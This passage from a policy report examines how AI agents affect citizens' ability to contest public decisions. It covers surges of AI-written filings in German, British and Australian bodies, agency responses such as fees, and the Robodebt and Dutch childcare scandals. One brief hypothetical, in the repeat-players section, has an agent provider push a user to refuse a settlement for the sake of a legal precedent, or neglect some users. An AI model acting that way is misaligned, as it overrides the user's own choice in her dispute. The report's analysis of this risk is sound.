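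But AI models that score higher on legal tests might help lawyers more than people without one. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that experts have already tidied up the questions in these tests. Someone without a lawyer may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from a legal test, and three small OpenAI models generally answered fewer correctly. The models were old and the sample was small, so current models may do much better. The broader concern still holds, because the people most likely to leave out a fact are also the least able to notice that the answer depends on it.

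None of these figures measure what the plaintiffs understood. A woman who spent weeks questioning a chatbot about her rights might understand her case well and still lose because the law is against her. Her case would count as a failure in the court records, while a plaintiff who settled without having read the complaint that AI wrote for her would count as a success. Win rates therefore don't show whether delegation weakened or strengthened anyone's ability to contest power.

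Researchers could look for signs of learning in court records by following people who sue more than once. If delegation teaches people, their second complaint should contain more of the facts that judges look for, even when they write it without AI. But a better model may have written the second complaint, so researchers would also need to know how each one was written. A hearing would be more informative, because the judge can ask the plaintiff what she is claiming and why. Few of these plaintiffs get that far, since almost half of the flagged cases that have closed ended before the defendant answered.

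## Public agencies facing AI-written requests, and how they respond

Citizens' power to contest a decision depends on how the institution responds as well as on their own skill. AI has made it easy to write objections, complaints and applications, but officials and judges still need time to deal with them. Some public bodies already blame AI for their growing workload, though judging by official figures, it seems to be only part of the reason. The main danger for people who contest decisions is how these bodies react, because the quickest ways to reduce demand do the most harm to people who have no agent.

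### How researchers found the surges

To find their 84 cases of agentic flooding, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to information requests. An AI model suggested 2,288 services and then searched the web for evidence about each, while a person reviewed the results. A service had to pass three tests:

- There is a specific way in which AI could make requests easier, such as by writing a complaint that people can send online.
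- Official statements or another good source show that demand has changed.
- The public body itself or a reputable outsider blames AI for the change.

The 84 candidates that passed, fewer than 4% of the total, were in 11 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84, and only outsiders blamed it in the other 26.

This method can't show that AI caused any of the surges. The researchers looked only for services with a surge, so they can't say how many similar services had none. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that a rival explanation would have to account for many separate bodies making the same mistake. But separate bodies could make the same mistake, since officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an overstretched office may find it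 a convenient explanation.

The dataset is better evidence of what the surges look like. Most came from people who wrote their requests with AI and submitted them by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. German social courts, for example, received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. Most people acted in good faith, but in Brazil some claimants used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefits.

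### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, and would hear the warehouse worker's appeal if she lived there. Schmitz and colleagues mention that caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025 and that the courts largely blamed AI. Official totals for whole states rose much less. The figures below come from Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), and announcements by Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026) and Medienservice Sachsen.

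| Courts | New cases, 2024 | New cases, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |
| Berlin | about 20,000 | 23,265 | +16% |
| Brandenburg | 9,888 | 10,758 | +9% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia (lawsuits only) | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |
| Saxony | about 13,900 | 15,063 | +8% |

These numbers aren't high by past standards. North Rhine-Westphalia's courts received between 74,000 and 90,000 lawsuits every year from 2014 to 2019. In Hesse, disputes about income support for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025 to 4,927, but there had been 6,793 in 2016, before people had chatbots to help them.

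The rise accelerated in 2026. Hesse's courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter, 46% more than a year earlier. Urgent applications, which ask a judge for a quick provisional order, made up 23% of them, up from an average of 15% in 2025. That is about 1,400 urgent applications, compared with about 760 in an average quarter of 2025.

Judges disagree about how much AI contributes to rising caseloads. In an interview for Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warned that a massive AI-driven increase in urgent cases could block the courts. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* also links the court's increase in urgent cases to AI. But Wilhelm Wolf, president of Hesse's higher social court, attributes the growing number of cases to the rising cost of living and expects benefit reforms to bring more. He does blame AI for making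 many submissions much longer without addressing what the claimant actually wants.

These are experienced judges' impressions, not measurements. Members of parliament from the AfD, an opposition party, asked the federal government whether AI-written filings were increasing in other kinds of courts too. The government replied that it had no reliable figures showing a recent rise (Bundesregierung, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026).

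Income support cases in Hesse rose by 42%, while accident insurance cases stayed the same. A chatbot can write either kind of lawsuit, so AI alone can't explain the difference. Hardship would mostly increase disputes about income support. However, people who live on that benefit can rarely pay a lawyer, so they may also have the most use for free help from a chatbot.

Hesse's courts largely kept up in 2025. With the same 82 judges' posts, they closed 8% more cases than in 2024, and their backlog grew by only 2%. The average lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20, while urgent cases took slightly less time. These figures don't support claims that the courts were blocked in 2025, though the first quarter of 2026 will have been harder.

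### British tribunals and Australian information requests

Britain's employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers. Most of these claims don't challenge the state, but they show how a public body copes with a surge. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026. In meeting minutes, judges called AI a likely reason claims had become more complex. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted in the article, replied that the delays began long before generative AI and that the tribunals had lacked resources for years. Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* reports that the tribunals closed 12% fewer individual claims than the year before, which supports her view. AI may have contributed to that drop by making each case slower, but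 it can't be the only reason for the backlog.

The judges are most worried about interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a sacked worker employed or paid until the full hearing. In Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), the two tribunal presidents estimate that they used to receive perhaps 20 applications a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about that many each month, often with signs of AI use. That would be an increase of more than a hundredfold. But the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper counted the published decisions on such applications in *Interim relief* and found that they had only roughly trebled since 2023. The count leaves out cases that settled before a decision, and decisions lag behind applications. Even so, the gap is large enough that the presidents' estimate needs to be checked against a count of applications.

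Workers also have a reason unrelated to AI to apply for interim relief. Tribunals are scheduling some ordinary hearings for 2030 but have to decide interim relief applications as soon as practicable, so a long queue makes applying more attractive. Tribunals then postpone other hearings to make room, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. Most applications fail, so many of the people who wait longer probably have stronger cases than those who go ahead of them.

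There is even less evidence about complaints to councils and other British public bodies. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes staff who blame chatbots for more and longer complaints, but it relies on their impressions and gives no counts.

Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. Such requests can embarrass governments, which often gives them a reason to want fewer. The Australian government's explanation therefore deserves more scrutiny than a benefits court's account of its own caseload.

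### What agencies do about it

Governments reacted explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly in small ways such as publishing guidance on AI use. They made requests harder to submit in 17% of cases, introduced AI tools in 25% and redesigned part of the service in 15%. The researchers didn't measure how well these responses worked or whom they harmed, but they draw on earlier research to argue that obstacles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. The last column of the table applies that argument to each response.

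| Response | Example | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Australia's proposal for information requests | People with little money or a small claim |
| Rate limits | A cap on claims per person | People with several genuine disputes |
| Identity checks | Digital identification before filing | People without the right documents or phone |
| Blocking automated visitors | Japan blocked some internet addresses during a consultation | People who need an agent because of a disability |
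| Batch dismissal | Public consultations in Germany and Japan | People whose own comments resemble a mass-produced text |
| Limits on length | Page and word limits in British employment tribunals | People who can't tell which documents matter |
| AI processing | Analysing comments on British local plans | People with unusual cases |
| Redesigned services | Structured forms instead of free text | People whose objection fits none of the boxes |

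Blocking automated visitors would stop few of the current requests, since most people paste AI-written text into the website themselves. It would also shut out anyone who can't use the website without an agent. Fees and rate limits may reduce the number of requests, but they don't shorten them. Identity checks work against organised campaigns and let agencies enforce a limit per person. They can also save people effort if the agency then fills in what it already knows about them.

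Limits on length address the judges' complaints most directly. The British tribunals now normally allow three hours for an interim relief application, including one hour for the judge to read the documents. If there is too much to read, the judge makes each side pick out its most important documents. This doesn't disadvantage a worker who wrote two clear pages herself, but a worker who sent 200 pages from a chatbot has to know her case well enough to choose, although she could ask the chatbot to help with that too.

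Batch dismissal is worse for citizens' ability to contest power because it removes the reason for taking part. If officials set aside a thousand similar comments at once, someone with a common objection can no longer expect anyone to consider her comment. Officials are right that a thousand generated texts don't prove that a thousand people care. But people who organise against a rule often send similar letters on purpose, and officials may not be able to tell such a campaign from one person using a chatbot.

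Better service design could reduce the workload without turning people away. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, suggests giving people simple digital access to the social courts, with assistance. A good form could ask for the decision, the reason for the objection and the evidence, which judges struggle to find in long AI-written submissions. It would also need a free-text field, because someone who thinks the rule itself is unfair won't find that objection on a list of common errors. Most of the redesigns in the dataset are much smaller, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine. Larger redesigns take years and often need new laws, whereas an agency that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once.

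### Who pays when the state adds a fee

German social courts generally don't charge claimants, and Wolf has suggested reconsidering this. taz reported in November 2026 that the state justice ministers want measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Such a fee could leave people without an agent worse off than before agents existed.

Suppose an appeal has a one-in-three chance of winning €300, so it is worth €100 on average. Writing it alone takes effort that a claimant values at €80, while using an agent takes effort valued at €10. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that people appeal whenever their expected winnings exceed the value of their effort.

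| Claimant | Effort | Fee | Total cost | Appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent, before the fee | €80 | €0 | €80 | Yes |
| With an agent, before the fee | €10 | €0 | €10 | Yes |
| Without an agent, after the fee | €80 | €30 | €110 | No |
| With an agent, after the fee | €10 | €30 | €40 | Yes |

The fee, like any other between €20 and €90, deters only people who write their own appeals, and they did not cause the surge. The court would have to charge more than €90 to deter claimants who use agents, but a much lower fee would already have driven away everyone else. If there is no fee, claimants without agents are still worse off because the surge makes them wait longer, but they can still appeal.

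A fee needn't work this way if courts waive it for poor people or refund it to those who win. But a waiver usually requires another form, which an agent would also make easier. In many countries, charging people to apply for a benefit is illegal anyway.

Governments can also discourage requests by making a successful request worth less. Schmitz and colleagues point out that budgets often assume that some eligible people won't claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its forecasts on past take-up. If agents help many more people claim, ministers may cut the payment or tighten the rules to stay within the budget. People who already claimed without help would then receive less because others had started claiming what the law promised them.

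### Unequal agents

Even if everyone had an agent, some people would have better ones. *Agentic Inequality* divides this inequality into availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on price, language and digital skills. Quality includes how well the agent reasons and whether it can use other systems, such as the user's files or a legal database. Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run at once.

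The model's quality may matter less than expected for an ordinary appeal. In the ranking of advice on food stamps, a very cheap model came close to the best one. Access to a claimant's records could matter more, since an agent can't cite a surgeon's report it has never seen. People who don't know which documents to give the agent would also get less from it.

The number of agents hardly matters to someone with one appeal, but it could matter a great deal in a public consultation. A company could use them to produce thousands of distinct comments on a planning rule, while a residents' group sends a dozen. If officials respond by ignoring the volume of comments, they take away one of the few advantages a large group of ordinary people has over a rich opponent.

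*Agentic Inequality* also warns that people with fewer alternatives will depend more on their agents, so an outage or a bad model would hurt them most. A well-off claimant whose agent fails can hire a lawyer. According to the parliamentary question about AI in the courts, Germany has only 1,619 specialist lawyers for social law, compared with 11,314 for employment law. If social courts start to expect submissions like those agents write, a claimant with neither an agent nor a lawyer will find it harder to be taken seriously.

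The paper suggests that governments could provide a public AI agent or subsidise private ones. Either would narrow the gap in access to agents, but a single public provider could leave everyone dependent on one system. Claimants might also doubt that an agent supplied by the state would argue as hard as it could against the state.

### When agents write to each other

An overloaded office has reason to use AI to read AI-written requests. For example, a claimant's agent might expand a short grievance into forty pages, which the court's software then summarizes in one. Later claimants then have no reason to keep their filings short, and their agents may write for the software instead of the judge, so both sides could end up exchanging text that no person has read.

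Where governments have introduced AI tools, the tools have so far mostly handled one limited step. The German federal government lists several court projects, including MAKI in Lower Saxony, for analysing files and submissions in mass proceedings. It insists that a human must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. In *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026), the state justice ministers support using AI in civil cases to organise files and set the two sides' arguments side by side, but call for transparency and respect for the parties' right to a hearing. For now, German judges have to examine AI-written submissions carefully, and the NRV warns that this may make claimants wait longer.

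Exchanges between machines would improve routine business. Nobody needs to read a change of address, and two systems can process it without human typing errors. Problems arise when the outcome depends on judgement. If the court's summary leaves out the surgeon's report, the judge may sign a decision without knowing the report exists. The claimant can't object to the omission if she never read her own appeal and doesn't know the report was its strongest part.

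Officials would also learn less from the cases they handle. A caseworker who reads twenty letters about the same confusing question may suggest changing the form. Software could also report the pattern, perhaps sooner, but someone would have to set it to look and then act on the result. A claimant who wants to show that a rule is unfair, rather than that the agency applied it wrongly, needs to reach someone with the authority to change it. A hearing in front of a person would keep that possible.

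### Demand that was always there

A surge may also come from people who always had good reason to complain but were deterred by complicated procedures. Officials could mistake their silence for satisfaction. Schmitz and colleagues note that the services with the most serious surges had relied on this deterrence to keep demand manageable.

Figures on German jobcentres, which administer income support, offer some evidence for this view. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) summarises an expert report presented by groups that advise claimants. From January to July 2026, objections to jobcentre decisions rose by 31% compared with the year before, lawsuits by about 19% and urgent court applications by 125%. The new rules on income support took effect only on 1 July, so they can explain little of these increases. The report suggests financial hardship as one cause, and one of the groups says that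 jobcentres have become harsher.

Many of the people who object are right. Claimants lodged about half a million objections in 2025, and jobcentres fully or partly corrected their decision in between a quarter and a third of the completed cases. If jobcentres completed about as many objections as they received, they made 125,000 to 170,000 corrections. Mistakes or omissions by the authorities were decisive in 51% of corrections. About a third of the completed lawsuits also led to at least a partial correction. The groups that presented the report have an interest in showing that claimants need more help, but these success rates are evidence against the idea that people mostly object for no good reason.

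The success rates are for 2025, though, and the new objections may be weaker. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had raised German claimants' chances in court, and American plaintiffs who sue without a lawyer still rarely win. If AI mainly helps people who were previously deterred from objecting, the share of objections that succeed should hold steady as their number grows, but it should fall if AI mainly produces hopeless ones. With 31% more objections, however, that share would have to fall by almost a quarter before fewer people won than the year before.

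A surge in objections also gives the state a reason to simplify, because every objection takes up an official's time. If authorities' mistakes cause half of the successful objections, making fewer mistakes would be a good way to reduce the workload. Clearer letters would also help, because people wouldn't have to object just to find out how the agency calculated their benefit.

Whether agencies do this depends on who has to deal with their mistakes. A jobcentre that makes many errors passes some of the work on to the social court, which can't correct the jobcentre's procedures and may ask for a fee to protect itself. The ministry that pays for the jobcentre may not pay for the court. Courts could help by regularly telling the ministry which kinds of decision they correct most often. AI could compile that list from the files it already helps courts organise.

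## Case studies of how two unlawful benefit schemes were challenged

Officials don't always learn when tribunals correct their decisions. In Australia and the Netherlands, people won their own cases long before anyone changed the rule that had harmed them. Australian officials kept raising unlawful debts for more than two and a half years after a tribunal first ruled against one. After the Dutch tax authority lost in the highest administrative court, it asked the winning side's lawyer for more paperwork.

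Official inquiries have since established much of who knew what and when. They are good evidence of what it takes to change a rule. Nobody involved had an AI agent, so we can only guess how agents would have affected events.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, which determined their payment for that fortnight. The government checked these reports against tax records, which covered the whole year. The system spread a person's yearly pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). If the average was higher, she had to either show that she hadn't hidden any income or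 repay part of her benefit.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then gets no more shifts, though her employer keeps her on the books. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat A$13,000 as income she had hidden.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay never changes, and few of them need benefits. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), by two lawyers who ran the case, 79% of the people affected by the scheme received payments that tend to go to people with casual or unstable work. Before Robodebt, if someone couldn't explain a mismatch, staff asked the employer or bank for records. Under the new system, claimants had to find the records themselves,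 and might need payslips from several years earlier. Without staff making these requests, the agency could raise 20,000 potential debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. The judgment also mentions many documented deaths connected to the debts.

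### Why tribunal wins did not stop the scheme

People who thought their debt was wrong could ask the benefits agency, Centrelink, to review it. Victoria Legal Aid reports that only 1.1% of debts got a formal internal review. Staff often wouldn't reconsider a debt until they saw payslips or bank statements, and many reviewers used averaging again.

The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where on 8 March 2017 the law professor Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of several rulings against the use of averaging. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister telling parliament that there had been 424 tribunal cases, and that the previous government had neither appealed against Carney's decision nor changed its policy.

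Officials kept the rulings quiet by not appealing. The tribunal didn't publish decisions like Carney's, but an appeal to its second tier would have made them public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later Royal Commission's finding that one department was "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed. Some officials hardly knew of the rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the woman who ran the internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

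The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that government lawyers raised the same problem in 2014, before the scheme began, advising that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in 2017, a senior official intentionally misled the investigators. In April that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The commission found that the senior official and another official had acted corruptly, but didn't refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

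The knowledge that could have stopped Robodebt in 2017 was therefore in unpublished rulings and internal advice. An AI agent could easily have spotted the faulty arithmetic, because the same income appeared in every fortnight. It would have had more trouble with the law, because a web search would have found critics who called the scheme unlawful and an Ombudsman's report that cleared it, but not the tribunal decisions.

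An agent might also have made the unlawful demand easier to tolerate. It could have used a claimant's email and bank account to gather her old payslips in minutes and get the debt cancelled. She would then have had less reason to ask why she had to disprove the debt at all.

### How Robodebt ended

People who received the letters began to compare their experiences in public, with help from community groups, academics and legal centres. Calls for help to Victoria Legal Aid rose 300%. No caller could tell from her own letter whether the rule was wrong or someone had made a mistake in her file. The lawyers heard the same story repeatedly, came to doubt that averaging was legal, and looked for a client who could take the question to a higher court.

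They chose Madeleine Masterton, who had studied and worked part-time. Centrelink was demanding A$3,725 from her, plus a 10% penalty. They filed her case in February 2019, and within a week Centrelink reduced the debt to A$603. It then recalculated the debt without averaging and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that this left the court with nothing to decide.

An AI agent acting only for Masterton could hardly have got her a better result, and it would have had no reason to continue the case. But if the government had made the same offer to every claimant who sued, the courts would never have reviewed the rule. Victoria Legal Aid therefore filed a second case in June 2019, for Deanna Amato.

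Amato had gone from full-time to casual work during the year, when she began studying. Averaging overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question. Centrelink had written to an address she had left almost three years before, so she learned of the A$3,215 debt only when the government took her tax refund of more than A$1,700. After she sued, Centrelink got her payslips from her employers and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Later calculations showed that it had underpaid her by about A$480. She got her refund back but went on with the case, partly because, in her words, "I feel bad for the tens of thousands of other people".

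An agent that monitored official mail might have discovered the debt a year earlier, but only if it checked more than her letterbox. If it had settled the matter then, the lawyers would have needed another client to challenge the scheme.

Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told staff to stop raising debts on averaging alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government confirmed that it did this after getting legal advice about the court challenges. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand for money from Amato was invalid. The case helped end Robodebt, alongside a Senate inquiry that was holding hearings at the time and a class action that the law firm Gordon Legal had announced. Unlike 424 tribunal cases, it forced the government to defend averaging in public or give it up.

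In the class action, the government agreed to cancel the debts and repay what it had collected, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the action covered about 648,000 people, only some of whom were due a payment.

A new government then set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. It uncovered evidence that officials had been warned about the law. An AI agent could not have found this evidence in a claimant's own papers. The evidence allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, roughly the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the first settlement and approved another with A$475 million in compensation.

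To make the tribunal's rulings better known, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that agencies bring important ones to the attention of senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish first-level decisions that matter for social security law or policy. It wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. These changes would also make AI agents more useful, because agents could find and cite more rulings.

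### Why Dutch parents kept losing

Robodebt's victims could win at the tribunal if they got that far. Dutch parents often lost because the courts sided with the tax authority.

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents a childcare allowance, and parents have had to pay part of the cost themselves. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how from 2009 the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who had not paid their full share, and later from parents who had made administrative errors such as leaving out a signature. The poorest families owed the most because they had received the largest allowances.

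The law didn't require this "all or nothing" approach. The government's lawyer had suggested reducing the allowance case by case, though he thought the stricter reading could also be argued. The authority chose the stricter reading and went to court to have it confirmed. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years. As late as 2018, it ruled that a parent had no right to any allowance because €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill was unpaid.

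The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 it judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan. Some risked losing their cars or homes. In 2020 the government checked a random sample of these judgments and found that 94% were unjustified by 2020 standards.

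An agent could have protected many of these families by reminding them to pay their share or to report that childcare had ended. But once the authority demanded the money back, an agent that estimated the odds from past rulings would have told most parents not to appeal. The estimate would have been right, but if enough parents had followed the advice, the Council of State would have had fewer cases in which to reverse its position.

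### How the Dutch scheme came apart

In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. It didn't tell them which documents were missing, so they couldn't say what was wrong with its decision. An AI agent couldn't have known which documents to send either. Many families objected anyway, and some waited more than two years for an answer.

Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the authority and to the National Ombudsman. The Ombudsman repeatedly referred her back to the authority's complaints department before he began an investigation in November 2016. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State found that the authority had broken the rules when it stopped payments in one of these cases.

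Five days later an official named Palmen, whom the authority's managers had asked to examine the affair, told them in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. The managers decided instead to go through the cases one by one. González Pérez went to talks expecting a general solution but received another request for documents. She broke off the talks and approached a member of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt.

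In August 2017 the Ombudsman published a report that recommended apologies and compensation. Ministers took it to be about one unfortunate case. When Omtzigt asked whether anyone had suffered unnecessary harm, the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, replied that there was no evidence of it. Wiebes later told the inquiry under oath that his answer had been idiotic.

The government's view changed after journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the finance ministry in May 2019 what evidence of fraud there had been at the childminding agency. To answer them, officials compiled a timeline and found that the authority's account of early warnings was wrong. On 4 June they concluded that the parents had been right. In October the Council of State abandoned the "all or nothing" rule, citing reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council on how badly it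 affected people. After pressure from members of parliament, the ministry stopped forced debt collection in all benefit cases in November.

The table shows what each of these turning points depended on. The last column is conjecture and assumes that each family had its own agent and that the agents shared nothing.

| Turning point | Knowledge it needed | Who had it | Likely effect of private agents |
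|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's complaints | Many families had received the same treatment | A lawyer with many of their files | Harmful, since each agent would see one file |
| The Ombudsman's report | How the authority had handled the whole group | The lawyer and the authority | Helpful if agents sent complaints to the Ombudsman, harmful if they settled first |
| The journalists' questions | The evidence of fraud didn't hold up | Officials, and reporters with sources | Small, since a family's papers wouldn't show it |
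| Pressure from parliament | Families elsewhere had the same problem | Parents who had called a hotline, whose cases the Socialist Party compiled | Helpful only if agents told parents about the hotline |
| The court's reversal | The harm was severe and the law allowed a milder reading | The Ombudsman, legal scholars and the government's lawyer | Mixed, with better arguments but perhaps fewer appeals |

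The ministry came close to ending the affair with private agreements. In June 2019 officials proposed to settle with each of the parents from the childminding agency, cancelling their debts and adding €5,000 in damages. The minister, Menno Snel, liked the idea but recalled warnings that such agreements could bind parents to confidentiality. He referred the question to an outside committee. By August the ministry knew of 8,405 parents in similar investigations elsewhere, more than half of whom still had debts. An AI agent would reasonably have advised a parent in debt to take the money, and the other parents might never have heard about the settlement.

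The inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. According to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021), at least 10,000 people were labelled as fraudsters, and the state promised each family at least €30,000.

A flat payment spares victims another fight over documents, but it is imprecise. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. The figure comes from insiders and internal documents, not from an audit. If it is roughly right, individual cases still need review after a rule is changed for everyone.

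### The limits of hindsight

Both scandals are famous because somebody exposed them. Agencies may have quietly dropped other bad schemes after enough people complained individually, and nobody would have held an inquiry into those. These two cases therefore can't prove that publicity is always necessary to end a bad scheme. In each country, several kinds of pressure also built up in the same months, so it is impossible to say how long the scheme would have lasted without, for example, the lawyers. Some of the accounts come from people with reputations to protect, including ministers who testified that they hadn't known.

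Private agents might also have ended Robodebt early without anyone noticing a pattern. The scheme made financial sense because Centrelink no longer had to ask employers for records and hardly anyone demanded a review. If agents had contested half of the debts, staff would have had to do much of that work. Centrelink might then have dropped averaging in 2016 as a waste of money, or it might have corrected the debts of people with agents and kept collecting from everyone else.

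Both schemes applied one faulty rule to thousands of people. Most disputes don't involve such a rule. If the assessor in the warehouse worker's case simply overlooked her surgeon's report, correcting that one decision is enough.

### One-off parties and repeat players

The two governments had the advantage of being what Galanter (1973), in *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, called "repeat players", who go to court often. He contrasted them with "one-shotters", who rarely go to court and tend to have few resources. A repeat player can learn from each case and prepare for the next. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects lawsuits over a particular part and pays for research to defend it. Repeat players also get to know judges and court clerks.

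Repeat litigants' most important advantage here is that they can "play for rules", as *The Two Motifs of “Why the ‘Haves’ Come Out Ahead”* (2024) discusses. They can accept losing or settling one case if that helps them keep a favourable rule. The Dutch tax authority went to court to get a precedent. Australian officials accepted defeats at the tribunal, where nobody would read about them, and dropped Masterton's debt when a higher court might have ruled on it. A one-off party usually just wants her money, so she has good reason to accept a settlement.

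Some scholars doubt that experience is what matters. *A Classic at 25* (2024) argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation. In these two scandals the state also held the documents, and it could take what it wanted from people's tax refunds or wages. An experienced opponent without those powers would have been much weaker.

Still, the Australians had a repeat player of their own in Victoria Legal Aid, which helped because it had heard from many people with the same problem and could bring a second case when the government made the first one pointless. A company whose agents serve many claimants could do this on a larger scale. If a tenth of the people with unlawful Robodebts had used the same agent, its provider would have had about 43,000 affected users. With their permission to compare cases, the provider could have noticed within weeks that the debts were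 calculated from identical fortnightly incomes, collected the tribunal rulings its users had won, and sent the strongest cases to a lawyer.

The provider would then face the same conflict as the lawyers. An agent loyal to Masterton should tell her to accept a debt of zero, even if a ruling in her case would help thousands of others. It could tell her about the others and let her choose, and Amato's reasons for suing suggest that some people would continue their cases. But a provider that cared mostly about the legal rule might push her to refuse the zero debt, or neglect users whose cases seemed likely to set a bad precedent.

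Like the lawyers who talked consumers out of their complaints, a company that sells AI agents might also avoid offending the government agency, because it needs the agency's website every day. It might settle thousands of cases in bulk instead of challenging the rule. Legal aid bodies in Australia also depend on the government, which helps to fund them, but Victoria Legal Aid sued it anyway. Its lawyers saw it as their job to get a ruling that would help people who weren't their clients, whereas a company that sells agents has no such duty unless someone imposes one.

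## Designing assistants that keep citizens able to contest

The people who design an AI agent decide how much of a dispute its user sees. An agent could win the warehouse worker's appeal overnight and tell her only the result, or it could win the appeal and leave her able to explain it at a hearing and recognise the same mistake next time. The screens below show her using the second kind. They are invented, because nobody has built and tested a complete agent of this kind, but researchers have tested several of its features separately, mostly on students and paid volunteers with nothing at stake.

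### A plain account before anything else

She photographs the refusal letter, and the assistant shows her this:

An assistant could help a citizen contest a refusal by summarising the agency's letter like this: "The agency refused your disability benefit on 3 March. It says you can still do work sitting down, and under the rule it used, people who can do seated work don't qualify. The letter doesn't list the jobs the agency has in mind. The last day to appeal is 3 April, and nothing has gone to the agency yet." The citizen could tap any sentence to see the relevant passage in the letter.

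The account contains no advice, because the claimant needs the facts before she can form her own view. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) includes a similar sample explanation for agencies to send with a refusal, covering what evidence an appeal would need. Caputo also warns that an agency could use such explanations to discourage appeals instead of giving its actual reasons. An assistant that works for the claimant should therefore separate what the letter states from any guess about the agency's reasons.

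The line about what the letter leaves out is based on *EJAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for residents preparing for a town hall about data centres. Among other things, the assistant points out missing data. The researchers tried it with 15 people but tested all its features together, so the study can't show what pointing out missing data contributes.

The evidence on linking an explanation to its source is better. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 Chinese readers without legal training to answer questions about two 14-page theft judgments. They read one as an ordinary PDF and the other in an AI reading tool with a summary, a timeline, a table of evidence and links to the court's text.

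| | PDF | AI reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer five questions | 14.69 | 10.44 |
| Workload, from 1 (low) to 7 | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Readers' own rating of their understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 (could be chance) |

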